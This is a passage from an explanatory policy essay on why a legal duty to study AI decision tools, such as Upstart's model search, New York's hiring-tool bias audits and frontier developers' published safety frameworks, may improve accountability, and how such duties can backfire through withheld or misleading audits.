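### Why a duty to study may still be worth having

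These duties can produce more than paperwork. Upstart changed its procedures, and the search found a specific model that would have narrowed the approval gap at a known loss of accuracy. Without the search, the company could have said that no such model existed, and no outsider could have contradicted it. The monitor also knows of other companies that used its reports to improve their own testing. Upstart was unusually cooperative, though. The monitor suspects that many companies would have shared less, and a legal duty would have to work on them too.

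A written record can also be useful later. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) argues that developers have little incentive to mislead in published reports, because regulators and others can use the reports if a safety claim proves false. The Midas Project could make its complaint only because OpenAI had published a framework, and Zhu needed the surviving older versions to count weakened commitments. Even New York's poor audits let researchers discover that some of the test data was random.

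New York also shows how this argument can backfire. A company that expects an honest report to be used against it may avoid the study, interpret the law so that it is exempt, or withhold the result. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers send every audit to the regulator, which would publish them all in one place. That would make it harder to withhold a bad result, provided the regulator also decides which tools the law covers.

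False reassurance is a more serious risk. One auditor in New York declared that tools had "passed" even though most applicants' demographic data was missing. A job seeker who reads that is worse informed than one who finds no audit. A study duty therefore needs to define a valid comparison, including which alternatives to test, what data to use, and how much loss of performance is acceptable.

This would not be difficult for many uses of AI. The welfare office could take 1,000 old applications whose correct outcome it knows, remove the decisions, and give the applications to the large model, to the simple program with a caseworker, and to caseworkers alone. It could then count how many eligible people each method would have turned away. The office could still choose the large model, but it would have to publish the counts with its reasons.
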